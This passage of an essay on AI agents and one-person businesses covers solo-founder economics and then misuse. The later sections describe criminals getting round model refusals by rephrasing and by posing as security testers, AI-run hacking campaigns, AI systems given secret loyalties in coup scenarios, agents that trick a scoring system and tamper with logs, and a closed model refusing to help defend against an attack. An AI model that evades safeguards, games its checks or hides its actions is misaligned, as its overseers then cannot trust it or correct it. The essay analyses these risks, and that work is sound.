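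The fall in demand for investment is more relevant to people working alone. AI can apparently reduce how much capital a young company thinks it needs, much as cloud computing did.

Everyone in the experiment had AI, so it measures the value of knowing where to use AI. It does not show how a start-up with AI compares with one without, or how one person compares with a team. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes an experiment in Kenya that did vary access. Randomly chosen small-business owners received an assistant based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It had no clear effect on performance on average, though the effect differed between owners. The assistant only gave advice, so the owners still had to choose what to ask, judge the answer and do the work.

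### How much of this is about agents

Most of these studies date the arrival of AI from ChatGPT's release. In 2022, ChatGPT could draft an advert or explain a tax form, but it could not log in to a courier's website and file a claim. Any effect on new businesses in 2023 must therefore have come mainly from AI that answered questions and wrote text or code for someone to use. The table shows how the studies of new businesses identify AI's influence.

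| Study | Latest data | How it identifies the influence of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | End of 2024 | Places with older AI patents, after ChatGPT's release |
| Bena and colleagues | Mostly 2024 | Industries whose tasks people gave to Claude in December 2024 |
| Kim and colleagues | July 2025 | Solo and team launches before and after ChatGPT's release |
| Palagashvili | March 2026 | Sectors where many businesses report using AI |

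None of these business statistics records whether a founder gave a goal to an AI agent. Even general AI use is hard to measure. Palagashvili notes that estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%. When the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any part of the business, the reported share rose from 10% to 17%.

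The evidence that businesses without employees use AI more than others is weak. In *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026), a Gusto survey of 1,051 founders, 60% had used AI to help start their business. But JPMorganChase studied small businesses' payments for AI services and found that those with employees adopted AI at nearly twice the rate of those without. Solo owners may use free versions or personal subscriptions, which such data miss. Still, if AI were the main reason people could manage without staff, one would expect solo owners to be among the most likely to pay for it.

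The timing of two recent changes offers some indirect evidence about agents. Nasdaq's institute links the rise in solo business applications since early 2025 to tools that write and run code with little supervision, and the gap between top and typical solo founders on Stripe also widened most in 2025. Both changes are consistent with agents helping a minority of founders a great deal, but they are equally consistent with many more people registering small businesses for other reasons while a few did well selling AI products.

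The closest examples of agent use come from the start-up experiment, where some companies handed whole sequences of work to AI. One company built a chain of AI steps that sorted bids, checked them against regulations and set prices. It went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers during the programme without hiring technical staff. Another replaced its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors with linked AI modules. The experiment did not measure how much of the overall gain came from handing over work in this way.

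Revenue, registrations and votes also do not measure operational scale. The growth of solo launches in fields that once needed teams is a partial proxy for it. A direct test would give agents to some solo owners and a chatbot to others, then track for a year how many kinds of work each owner handled, how many hours they spent checking the output and how much work they still paid other people to do.

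## What one-person companies still get from others

Employee counts leave out people who work for a business without being on its payroll. At Medvi, the best-known company run by one or two people, outsiders do the work that customers pay for.

### Who does the work at Medvi

Medvi sells compounded weight-loss drugs, which a pharmacy prepares itself in place of the manufacturer's branded product. The company employs no doctors and makes no medicines. It relies on two outside software platforms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, to connect each customer with a doctor, who decides whether to prescribe, and a pharmacy, which ships the drug.

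AI tools did much of the rest at first. According to The Star, the tools wrote the website's code and text, made pictures and videos for adverts, answered customers and analysed sales. Gallagher also built agents to pass information between his software systems.

Medvi made a net profit of $65 million on sales of $401 million in 2025, a margin of 16.2%, compared with 5.5% at Hims & Hers. Medvi's figures are better supported than most start-ups' claims because it let the New York Times check its accounts. Most of the other $336 million went on telehealth platform fees, marketing and software. Medvi's two-person payroll is a poor measure of how much labour the business uses, since other companies pay the doctors and pharmacists.

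As Medvi grew, Gallagher replaced several of his AI tools with people. When customers wanted a human, the chatbot transferred them to his mobile phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls before the two platforms took over. He moved from AI accounting tools to an accounting firm and from an online legal service to a law firm. He also hired media agencies and two contract engineers, and his brother now filters his messages. Checking is worth paying for at this scale, because when a company takes in more than $3 million a day, an error in the accounts can easily cost more than an accountant.

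### What went wrong at Medvi

Some early mistakes were cheap to fix. Medvi's chatbot invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and told customers that the company sold hair-loss drugs when it did not.

The advertising caused more serious trouble. Harrison Dupré's 2025 article *This Sleazy GLP-1 Prescription Site Is Using Deepfaked “Before-and-After” Photos* reported that Medvi's pictures of successful patients were old photographs of other people with the faces changed by AI. Gallagher later acknowledged that the first website had used such pictures.

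In April 2026, Buntz found more than 5,000 active Medvi adverts on Meta's platforms (*The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, 2026). Many ran under the names of doctors who appeared not to exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that perhaps 30% of Medvi's advertising came through affiliates, outside marketers paid to send it customers. He said company policy was to label AI-generated doctors or not use them, and that Medvi worked to remove adverts that broke the policy. The number of active adverts fell to about 2,800 after Business Insider asked about them.

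Looking at 5,000 adverts for one minute each would take one person 83 hours, about two working weeks. A larger company would normally have staff to do this. But lack of time may not fully explain it, because Gallagher publicly compared the AI-generated doctors to the stock photographs that ordinary advertisers use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter about Medvi's marketing on 20 February 2026. According to the letter, a Medvi website falsely suggested that the company compounded the drugs itself and implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. Medvi replied in April that the site belonged to an affiliate and that Medvi had never received a letter from the FDA.

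The evidence fits that account poorly. Buntz points out that the letter is addressed to "MEDVi, LLC". In *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, Harrison Dupré adds that the site carried no notice that an affiliate ran it and listed Medvi's own help address. Medvi's main website had also shown the kind of Medvi-branded bottles that the FDA objected to. However, the FDA sent similar warnings to dozens of companies.

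Medvi is also exposed to its suppliers' failures. In January 2026, an intruder broke into the systems of one supplier, OpenLoop, and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. OpenLoop has confirmed that the breach affected at least 68,160 people in Texas alone. A company that rents its medical operations can switch suppliers after a breach, but it cannot secure a supplier's computers itself.

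### Base44 and Polsia

Base44 lets people create software by describing what they want to a chatbot. Wix, a website-building company, bought it for $80 million in June 2025, about six months after Maor Shlomo started it. Çelebi (2025) reports in *Wix acquires AI coding startup Base44 for $80M* that Base44 had eight employees. Globes' *Wix acquires Israeli vibe coding co Base44* reports six, all hired the month before the sale. If Globes is right, Shlomo built the product and attracted most of its early customers without employees, but Base44 was no longer a solo business when he sold it.

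The reports also differ on retention bonuses. Çelebi reports that $25 million of the price would go to the eight employees, an average of more than $3 million each. Maginative's *This 6-month-old AI startup just sold to Wix for $80 million* describes the bonuses as additional to the price and intended mostly to keep Shlomo. Under either account, Wix was paying a great deal to keep people as well as to buy software.

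Base44's finances are less clear than Medvi's. Nolan reports nearly $1.5 million in subscription revenue within a month of launch, while Maginative reports a profit of $189,000 in the month before the sale. The $1.5 million may be a yearly rate, which start-ups often quote, or the company may have had high costs.

Shlomo tracked where his time went and built agents to take over the most time-consuming jobs. The agents sorted user feedback for product ideas, searched the site for confusing features and ran tests. Another program turned his latest code changes into marketing posts. He shut down his customer support bot after two weeks because he needed to read the complaints himself to understand how people were using the product.

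Shlomo told Nolan that he sold to Wix partly because he lacked the consumer marketing expertise to build a global company. Agents could write his posts every day, but Wix had spent years learning how to reach the public.

Ben Broca's Polsia offers AI agents that build and run businesses for its customers. Broca calls himself a solo entrepreneur, but told Fortune (2026) that he works with an outsourced "virtual team". A law firm acts as his general counsel, and another company supplies the infrastructure for his agents.

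The evidence for Polsia's revenue is weaker than for that of the other two companies. Fortune's reporter was sceptical of all revenue claims by AI start-ups, and Broca replied that users' engagement suggested some stability. Engaged users may well keep paying, but Polsia is a young business, and its revenue also depends on its customers' own companies surviving.

### The people solo owners pay

Ordinary solo businesses also rely on other people. Bowen (2026), in *Not So Solo*, measured how many American solo owners pay contractors, using payment records from the payroll company Gusto and linked bank accounts. In 2025, 43.5% paid at least one. Of those, 61% paid two or more, and 13% paid ten or more. About one solo owner in eighteen therefore paid ten or more contractors over the year, though not necessarily at the same time.

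The median length of these relationships is five months, and about a third last at least a year. The typical owner who uses contractors spends about 10% of revenue on them, and a quarter of such owners spend more than 25%.

In some industries, contractors do the main work of the business. Clinicians make up 46% of the contractors that solo health businesses pay, and sales agents make up 64% of those in property. Elsewhere, owners mostly hire contractors for support work. Across all industries, 27.2% of contractors do creative and media work, such as graphic design, and 14% do business and financial work, such as bookkeeping.

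Bowen estimates that American solo businesses pay contractors about $72 billion a year, with a plausible range of $66 billion to $81 billion. That would cover about 1.1 million full-time salaries at the median wage. The total could be too high because the estimate applies the 43.5% rate to all 30.4 million solo businesses, including those with sales below $5,000, which seem less likely to hire help. Gusto's customers are also probably more likely than other owners to pay someone. The total could also be too low, because the method uses the median share of revenue spent on contractors and so gives little weight to the heaviest spenders.

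The $72 billion is only about 4% of solo businesses' total revenue, so most of these businesses are still mainly one person's work. But the figure presumably leaves out most fees to larger suppliers, such as the platforms behind Medvi. Many contractors are also solo owners, so some of the money moves from one solo business to another.

Agents could reduce this spending, since owners already use them for design and bookkeeping, among other jobs. Nolan writes that AI tools can now do many of the jobs for which start-ups used to hire outside contractors. Gusto's figures cover only one year, so they cannot show whether this is happening. Agents will not replace the clinicians as easily, because a solo practice needs their licences as well as their knowledge.

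### China's one-person companies

Chinese officials and investors use the English abbreviation OPC for a one-person company that runs on AI. Some local governments support these companies with cheap offices and subsidised computing. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, a large annual technology meeting in Wuzhen, featured them for the first time, with a series of events. Gong Jinhui, a columnist for the Chinese technology site DoNews, wrote that several exhibitors had workable businesses selling abroad and used agents to handle market research, adverts in several languages, customer questions and order records.

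Gong thinks the model suits online retail, translation, design and other work that a business can split into standard steps and deliver digitally. He expects it to fail in construction, medical services and custom manufacturing, which need people on site, formal qualifications or someone who can accept responsibility. Medvi is a partial counterexample, because it entered medicine with hardly any staff by paying companies that already had doctors and pharmacies. It still had trouble with regulators.

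Founders' accounts are much less cheerful than the exhibition. Huxiu's *跟风“一人公司* (2026), whose title refers to people following the one-person company trend, reports interviews with five people who had tried it. These are anecdotes from people the journalists chose, most of whom had been in business for only a few months.

- A software architect in Chengdu left a large technology company in January 2026. He worked nine or ten hours a day, six days a week, and had earned nothing by June. His two finished products had no users.
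- A product manager in Hangzhou made four products in two months, and nobody used any of them. AI had reduced the time he needed for a trial website from a month to two hours. His total revenue was a little over 2,000 yuan, while his old job had paid 30,000 yuan a month.
- A programmer in Shenzhen agreed a consulting project worth 100,000 yuan, but the client cancelled it after paying a deposit of 20,000. Another client never paid the final instalment, and he went back to employment.
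- A former art worker spent two weeks on a tool for choosing shares before discovering that he could not get live prices through a public data service.
- A corporate trainer was earning about 20,000 yuan a month. He had met 50 or 60 founders of AI one-person companies and thought about a fifth could support themselves, while fewer than a tenth earned as much as in their old jobs.

The trainer's estimate is one person's impression of his acquaintances, so it is weak evidence of the failure rate in China. The accounts are more useful for identifying what was missing. Four of the five people could make things quickly, but AI did not find them customers, get clients to pay or show them early enough that an idea was bad.

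People still try because AI costs far less than an employee. The Chengdu architect paid 150 yuan a month for a GPT subscription and estimated that a marketing employee would cost 7,000 or 8,000, so the subscription would pay for itself if it did about 2% of the employee's useful work. He also warned that the people behind some widely shared success stories leave out marketing costs or a large team, and make money by selling courses.

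Subsidies address only part of the problem. Free computing would have saved the architect 150 yuan a month, but a single paying customer would have shown him whether his product was worth continuing.

### When a provider withdraws a model

The former art worker spent nearly a month getting reliable access to foreign AI models, with blocked accounts and failed purchases along the way. People who run a business with agents depend on a few AI developers and on the governments that regulate them.

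American customers briefly had the same problem in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The order also interrupted the freelance test of Fable 5, one of the withdrawn models.

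The damage to small businesses was probably limited because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order. Few owners could have rebuilt their work around it by then, and older models remained available. A similar order against a model that people had used for a year would do more damage. Suppose the teapot shop's agents handle 40 jobs a day, and the replacement model can do only 30 of them. Over 19 days, the owner would have to do 190 jobs herself. At 20 minutes each, they would add about 63 hours to her normal work.

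A company with staff would also lose its agents during the interruption, but its employees would still know how to do some of the work. An owner who has never matched the courier's invoices herself would first have to learn how. Ordinary business decisions by AI developers can cause similar trouble. Gong lists price rises, changes to models and the closure of connected tools as events that could stop a one-person company's whole operation.

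The owner can prepare by keeping instructions and records outside any one provider's system and testing a second model on her usual jobs. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more protection because a developer cannot recall copies that people already have. One of them, GLM-5.2, did almost as well as Fable 5 in Composio's test on live business accounts. The owner would still need a computer powerful enough to run one, and she would probably rent that computer from another company.

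### Ten thousand agents

Some organisations can afford far more agents than an individual can. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of one agent running continuously.

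At an illustrative price of $1 per agent-hour, the work would have cost $880,000. Gallagher's starting budget of $20,000 would have paid for the same 10,000 agents for two hours.

But the cost of a given ability is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the illustrative $880,000 for the Navier–Stokes work would fall to about $68,000 after one year and $5,200 after two. The cost of some abilities has fallen even faster. Answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. However, these are prices for answering test questions, and the cost of long projects with thousands of agents may fall at a different rate.

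Cheaper computing lets one person do more, but it doesn't necessarily close the gap with organisations. In two years, $5,200 might buy what OpenAI did in September 2026, but $880,000 would then buy 169 times as much.

OpenAI could use 10,000 agents partly because a computer could check the final proof. Extra computing therefore gives large organisations a greater advantage in mathematics and software than in work that people judge by taste.

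### Who could fall behind

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) examines how unequal access to AI agents could produce unequal power and opportunities. It distinguishes between the availability, quality and quantity of agents. The former art worker had a problem with availability when his accounts were blocked. An owner who can afford only a weaker model has a problem with quality, and one who can run only five agents against a competitor's five thousand has a problem with quantity.

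They argue that this differs from earlier digital divides because agents act for people and can compete directly with each other. A slow computer didn't make its owner worse at negotiating a lease. But if the teapot shop's weaker agent negotiates with a landlord's stronger one and accepts a rent 3% higher than it needed to, the shop's owner loses $1,080 a year on a rent of $3,000 a month. She may never find out, because she sees only the final offer.

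The same paper argues that agents could reduce inequality under the right conditions. The owner may never have been able to afford a professional negotiator, so even a mediocre agent could get her a better lease than she would get alone. Whether she gains depends on how much her agent helps and how good the other side's agent is.

Successful founders also have advantages besides access to agents. Before Medvi, Gallagher had run a watch business with 60 employees that never made a profit. Shlomo had spent seven years building a data company with more than 100 employees. Kobie Fuller, an investor who has advised Gallagher, attributes his success to knowing both marketing and the latest AI. Broca says he wants to help the "99%" of people without technical skills or connections, but even the product manager in Hangzhou, who had technical skills and good tools, found no users.

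### What agents supply and what an owner can rent

The table shows which of the eight things that a company supplies can now come from agents, and which an owner can buy from other people or firms.

| What a company supplies | What agents provide | What an owner can rent or buy | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | Much routine computer work, at any hour | Contractors, couriers, call centres | More of the owner's own time |
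| Varied skills | Usable work in many fields | Lawyers, accountants, doctors | The knowledge to judge all of it |
| Coordination | Order tracking and links between software systems | Platforms that combine several suppliers | Authority over outside suppliers |
| Checking | Checks against clear rules | Audits and expert reviews | A colleague who can stop the owner |
| Capital | Lower start-up costs | Loans and investment, if someone agrees | Savings to last until customers arrive |
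| Reputation | Adverts and quick replies | Advertising space and a marketplace's ratings system | A record of good service |
| Legal standing | None | Company registration and licensed suppliers | A way to hand over all responsibility |
| Continuity | Work while the owner sleeps | Emergency cover and a second AI provider | Someone ready to take over |

Gong considers the lack of a successor a serious obstacle to winning large orders, because customers worry about what will happen if the founder falls ill. The owner of the teapot shop could pay another potter to be on call, but that potter would need to know the business well enough to step in. Keeping someone that well informed costs nearly as much as employing them part-time.

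Renting also makes it easier for competitors to copy a business. A customer's lawsuit against OpenLoop and a pharmacy describes Medvi, which is not a defendant, as one of dozens of online shops that use OpenLoop's network. If the shops have the same doctors, pharmacies and shipping, they can compete on little except price and advertising. That gives each a strong reason to exaggerate, and a two-person company has few people who might object.

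## Deliberate harm by individuals with agents

An accomplice can object to a crime, just as an employee can object to a misleading advert. Accomplices can also tell the police, talk too much or make a mistake that exposes everyone. Large crimes and abuses of power have usually needed many people, so the need for accomplices has been an unplanned safeguard. AI agents weaken this safeguard when they do the accomplices' work.

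### How much protection accomplices give

Suppose each person in a plan has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, whatever the others do. With n people, the chance that nobody refuses or reports it is 0.95 to the power of n. The last column shows the same calculation for people the organiser has chosen more carefully.

| People who must cooperate | Plan goes unhindered if 5% refuse or report | Plan goes unhindered if 1% do |
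|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

The calculation treats people's decisions as independent, but accomplices influence each other. One person's refusal can give others the courage to refuse, while fear or shared beliefs can keep a whole group loyal. In the extreme case where all fifty always decide alike, the plan goes unhindered 95% of the time, the same as with one person. The calculation also covers only people who know enough to object, which excludes someone who rents out a van without knowing its purpose.

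An AI agent can also refuse, but fifty copies of one model resemble a group whose members always make the same decision. A person can also repeat a request and needs the model to agree only once, whereas an organiser who needs fifty people must persuade all of them. If the model refuses 95% of requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is about 92%.

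A plan that nobody hinders can still fail, because the victims may have good defences or the plan may be a bad one. Accomplices contribute skill and notice mistakes, and a person working without accomplices loses that help unless agents provide it.

### Two early cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an individual criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The agent read the victims' financial records to work out how much ransom to demand, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The report gives no figure for what the criminal received.

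Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a criminal team. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, made a narrower claim in an interview quoted by OODA Loop, about what a "sophisticated actor" could do alone. The case is therefore better evidence that agents increase what a skilled criminal can do than that they make the skill unnecessary.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the second case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. At those rates, one operator could supervise roughly 24 to 30 such jobs at a time.

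The spies had to check Claude's work, just as business owners have to check the work of their agents. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. But a stolen password is easy to check by trying to log in, so break-ins suit agents better than many honest jobs do.

### The cases of 2026

The table lists some of the most important cases reported in 2026. Most come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The website break-ins come from *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The campaign with 12 agents comes from *BOSSAI*, research by Acronis, which sells security software.

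| Case | Who was behind it | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts from European political parties, media and think tanks | One French-speaking activist | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | One person | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories |
| Break-ins at online shops and company websites | One Chinese-speaking hacker | More than 1,200 sites tried, more than 100 companies breached |
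| Attacks that included Taiwan's emergency services | One operator with 12 agents | Targets in 11 countries |
| Data theft and extortion | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang | Data from about 200 clients of one software supplier, among other thefts |
| Spying on governments and companies | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Spying centred on Ukraine | A suspected Russian state group | More than 20 organisations targeted |

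The French-speaking activist's campaign shows most clearly how agents widen the range of work one person can do. Besides breaking into organisations, the activist built a dark-web service with tens of millions of records, where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. One of the campaign's thefts yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A person working alone would once have struggled to steal, organise and publish so much data.

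The website break-ins show how cheap an attack can be. The hacker's instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long, and successful break-ins typically took the agents about 23 hours. The AI for the whole campaign cost roughly $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. Only about 8% of the attempts succeeded. A thief can accept a success rate that would be terrible for an agent packing goods, because a failed attempt costs the thief almost nothing and the victim bears the harm.

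The number of breaches may overstate the damage. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere, which makes farm equipment, found no sign of access to sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate product support site.

*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies but left serious security holes in his own work. He left the software that ran his agents exposed on the internet, which allowed Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, to watch him. An experienced accomplice might have noticed the mistake. Agents seem to have improved the hacker's attacks more than his ability to avoid being watched.

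Published cases suggest that AI is doing more of the work in hacking attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database introduced in Miessler's *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), listed 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. AI only assisted a person in 197 of them, did part of the attack in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. AI did at least part of the attack in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026.

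The database covers only attacks that someone noticed and wrote up, and only 57 of the 289 were reported by two or more independent publishers. It also leaves out attacks that didn't use AI. It therefore can't show whether individuals now cause more harm in total, or whether criminals are using new tools for crimes they would have committed anyway.

### What criminals still needed an organisation for

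US agencies blame a North Korean state group, rather than a lone criminal with agents, for the largest theft of 2026, according to *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). North Korea denies responsibility for the theft, which hit the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October. Binance says the campaign began in June, and that the attackers used fake job interviews to reach its engineers. They also took over one of the exchange's own AI tools. Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during the year.

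Agents could make that kind of persistence easier. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, 58 attempts have a 69% chance of at least one success, and an individual can make far more attempts with agents than without. An individual would find it harder to keep the money. Blockchain security firms counted about 40,000 transactions as the thieves moved the stolen money between accounts. Software can make those transfers, but it cannot protect someone from arrest as a government can.

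Propaganda campaigns have also relied on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russians ran a false research centre in Latin America. Local employees, not AI, produced much of its published research, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI found that these employees apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation", so they could not have refused to take part in it.

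Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operatives also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. AI was helping an existing bureaucracy here, not replacing it. The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

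Agents can write any number of articles, but they do not supply readers. Most of the propaganda that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine interest. A French advertising firm published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 false news sites, and hardly anyone responded. The campaigns with the widest reach ran on state radio and television. Propagandists who use AI have the same problem as the founders in China who made products quickly but found no users.

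Anthropic also found that people still choose the targets, review the results and turn stolen data into money. In several of its most serious cases, a person directed every step, so the amount of work AI does is a poor measure of the harm. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that the company also stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. Violence requires even more human work, however, because a person who gets advice from AI on making such weapons still has to obtain and handle the materials.

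### Leaders who need fewer helpers

A person who already runs a government or an army has the money, reputation and legal standing that agents do not give a lone criminal, but cannot be certain that subordinates will obey. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check.

Even a dictator today relies on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to carry out orders. Both groups have sometimes refused, and a leader who expects refusal may never try to seize power. If AI could do the jobs of soldiers and civil servants, a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup without their support, including in an established democracy.

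Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could help someone carry out a coup. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone who builds AI could give it a secret loyalty that remains after others adopt it, for example in military robots that have passed security tests. A few officials could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are most likely to attempt such a coup.

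One objection is that AI is far from able to replace a state's personnel. The argument is about systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, and controlling a city would also take many robots or willing soldiers. The objection is a good reason to doubt that such a coup is possible now, but a weaker reason to delay safeguards, since governments may take years to agree on rules for military AI.

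Courts, parliaments and rival agencies could also use AI to detect a plot and organise against it. This defence fails if one group has exclusive access to much better systems, so its strength depends on how widely governments and companies share them.

AI systems might also refuse to take part. A model trained to obey the law could be a better safeguard than an official, since nobody can bribe it or threaten its family. But its refusal would depend on whoever trained it, and a leader who controls the training can change every copy at once.

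A would-be dictator would also take a large risk. After replacing the people who could report on the AI or restrain it, the leader would have to trust the AI completely. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the leader might keep formal authority while the AI gained real authority. This risk could deter a cautious leader, but it would make a reckless leader's attempt more dangerous for everybody.

The argument that needing fewer helpers weakens a check is convincing, but it is much less certain when AI could replace enough of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several parties. They also suggest that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. These measures would restore some independence between decisions, because a plotter would have to corrupt several models instead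 of one.

Wider access to AI systems makes power harder to monopolise, but it also gives more individuals tools they could misuse. Sharing a system with courts and rival agencies, rather than letting anyone download it, avoids most of this risk.

### Refusals and account bans

A model's refusal can stop a casual user, but determined people tend to rephrase the request. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The Chinese spies of 2025 pretended to be doing legitimate security testing. They also gave Claude small jobs that looked harmless on their own, which hid the plan from the model, as with the researchers in Latin America.

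Refusals can also obstruct the victims of an attack, because defending a computer system involves many of the same tasks as attacking one. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first asked a closed model for help. The model refused, and the company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

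Account bans make refusals more effective by limiting the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of ending in a ban, and otherwise the person can try again. Someone with one account then has a 20% chance of succeeding before being banned. Someone with 29 accounts, as the propagandist in Bangladesh had, has a 99.8% chance of succeeding with at least one of them, if each account has the same independent chance.

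Criminals also use other people's accounts. The French-speaking activist used stolen access to AI services for a month, which hid the campaign among the account owners' ordinary requests and left the owners with the bill. AI developers still have an advantage over social media companies, because they can sometimes see a propaganda campaign while its organisers are planning it. Anthropic shut down several such campaigns before they had built an audience.

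Freely downloadable models limit both defences. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't see their requests or close their account, and they can retrain the model to refuse less. Such models trail the best closed ones, by six to seven months in cybersecurity according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

Refusals and bans on the best models therefore mostly delay attackers, which helps if defenders repair their systems before the downloadable models catch up. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, to help them secure their software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The delay helps less against crimes that do not need the best model. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, all the misuse in Anthropic's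 2026 report involved its less powerful models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that open-weight models could lead to devastating cyberattacks and has raised the possibility of government restrictions. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit commercially from such restrictions. Others argue that open-weight models help defenders more than attackers, and the Hugging Face case supports them. Neither side has good evidence on the overall balance, since one rescued company doesn't show how many attacks the same models made possible.

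### Identity checks and defenders' agents

Identity checks at banks and trading platforms work the same way whichever AI model a criminal uses. Someone who steals money eventually has to spend it or convert it into ordinary currency, which usually means dealing with a company that can ask who they are. After the Binance theft, other platforms helped freeze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

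These checks can fail too. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report used automation to open accounts that passed identity verification, then saved them for later use. Payment checks also don't stop someone who wants to publish private records or damage a hospital's computers rather than make money.

Defenders can also use agents, and they benefit from the same low prices as attackers. The hacker who tried more than 1,200 sites spent about $4 on each. The teapot shop's owner could presumably have an agent search her website for weaknesses for a similar sum, if the model agreed to do it. She would still need someone to fix any it found, and she would have to repeat the search as attackers' models improved.

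Cheap attacks matter most to small businesses. Suppose an online shop's customer records are worth $200 to a thief. If breaking in takes $2,000 worth of a skilled person's time, the theft loses money, but if an agent can do it for $50, the theft is profitable. Until now, small shops have been partly protected because attacking them was unprofitable. Without that protection, a shop's safety will depend largely on the company that hosts its website, which can find a weakness once and repair it for thousands of shops.

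## Accidents, missing safeguards and who pays for the harm

Agents can also do serious damage by accident. A company that hands work to agents already has routines for catching mistakes, because it needed them for its employees. The owner of the teapot shop has to catch mistakes herself, and if one causes enough damage, she may be unable to pay for it.

### What a second person catches

Organisations have routines for catching errors and abuse, which accountants call internal controls. Suppose a homeware retailer buys $4,000 of teapots. One employee requests the payment, another approves it, and a third later compares the bank statement with the deliveries. Auditors recheck a sample of payments. A lawyer reads the supplier's contract before anyone signs it, and people can complain to someone other than the person they are complaining about.

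Each check removes some of the errors that the previous one missed. If one payment request in 200 is wrong, the approver stops 80% of those errors, and the person who checks the bank statement corrects half of the rest, one request in 2,000 causes a lasting loss. Without either person, the shop has these losses ten times as often. Real checks work less well if the approver trusts the colleague who made the request.

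Employees also report wrongdoing that no routine was designed to find. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of fraud by people working for an organisation. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A solo owner has no employees to warn her. Her customers can, but she may never see their complaints if the agent that caused the trouble also answers them.

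A person working alone can hire an accountant and a lawyer, but they usually see only what she shows them, often weeks later. Organisations with far more staff fail too. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found OpenAI's agents working together for days to trick a scoring system and trying to tamper with logs.

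### Deleted data

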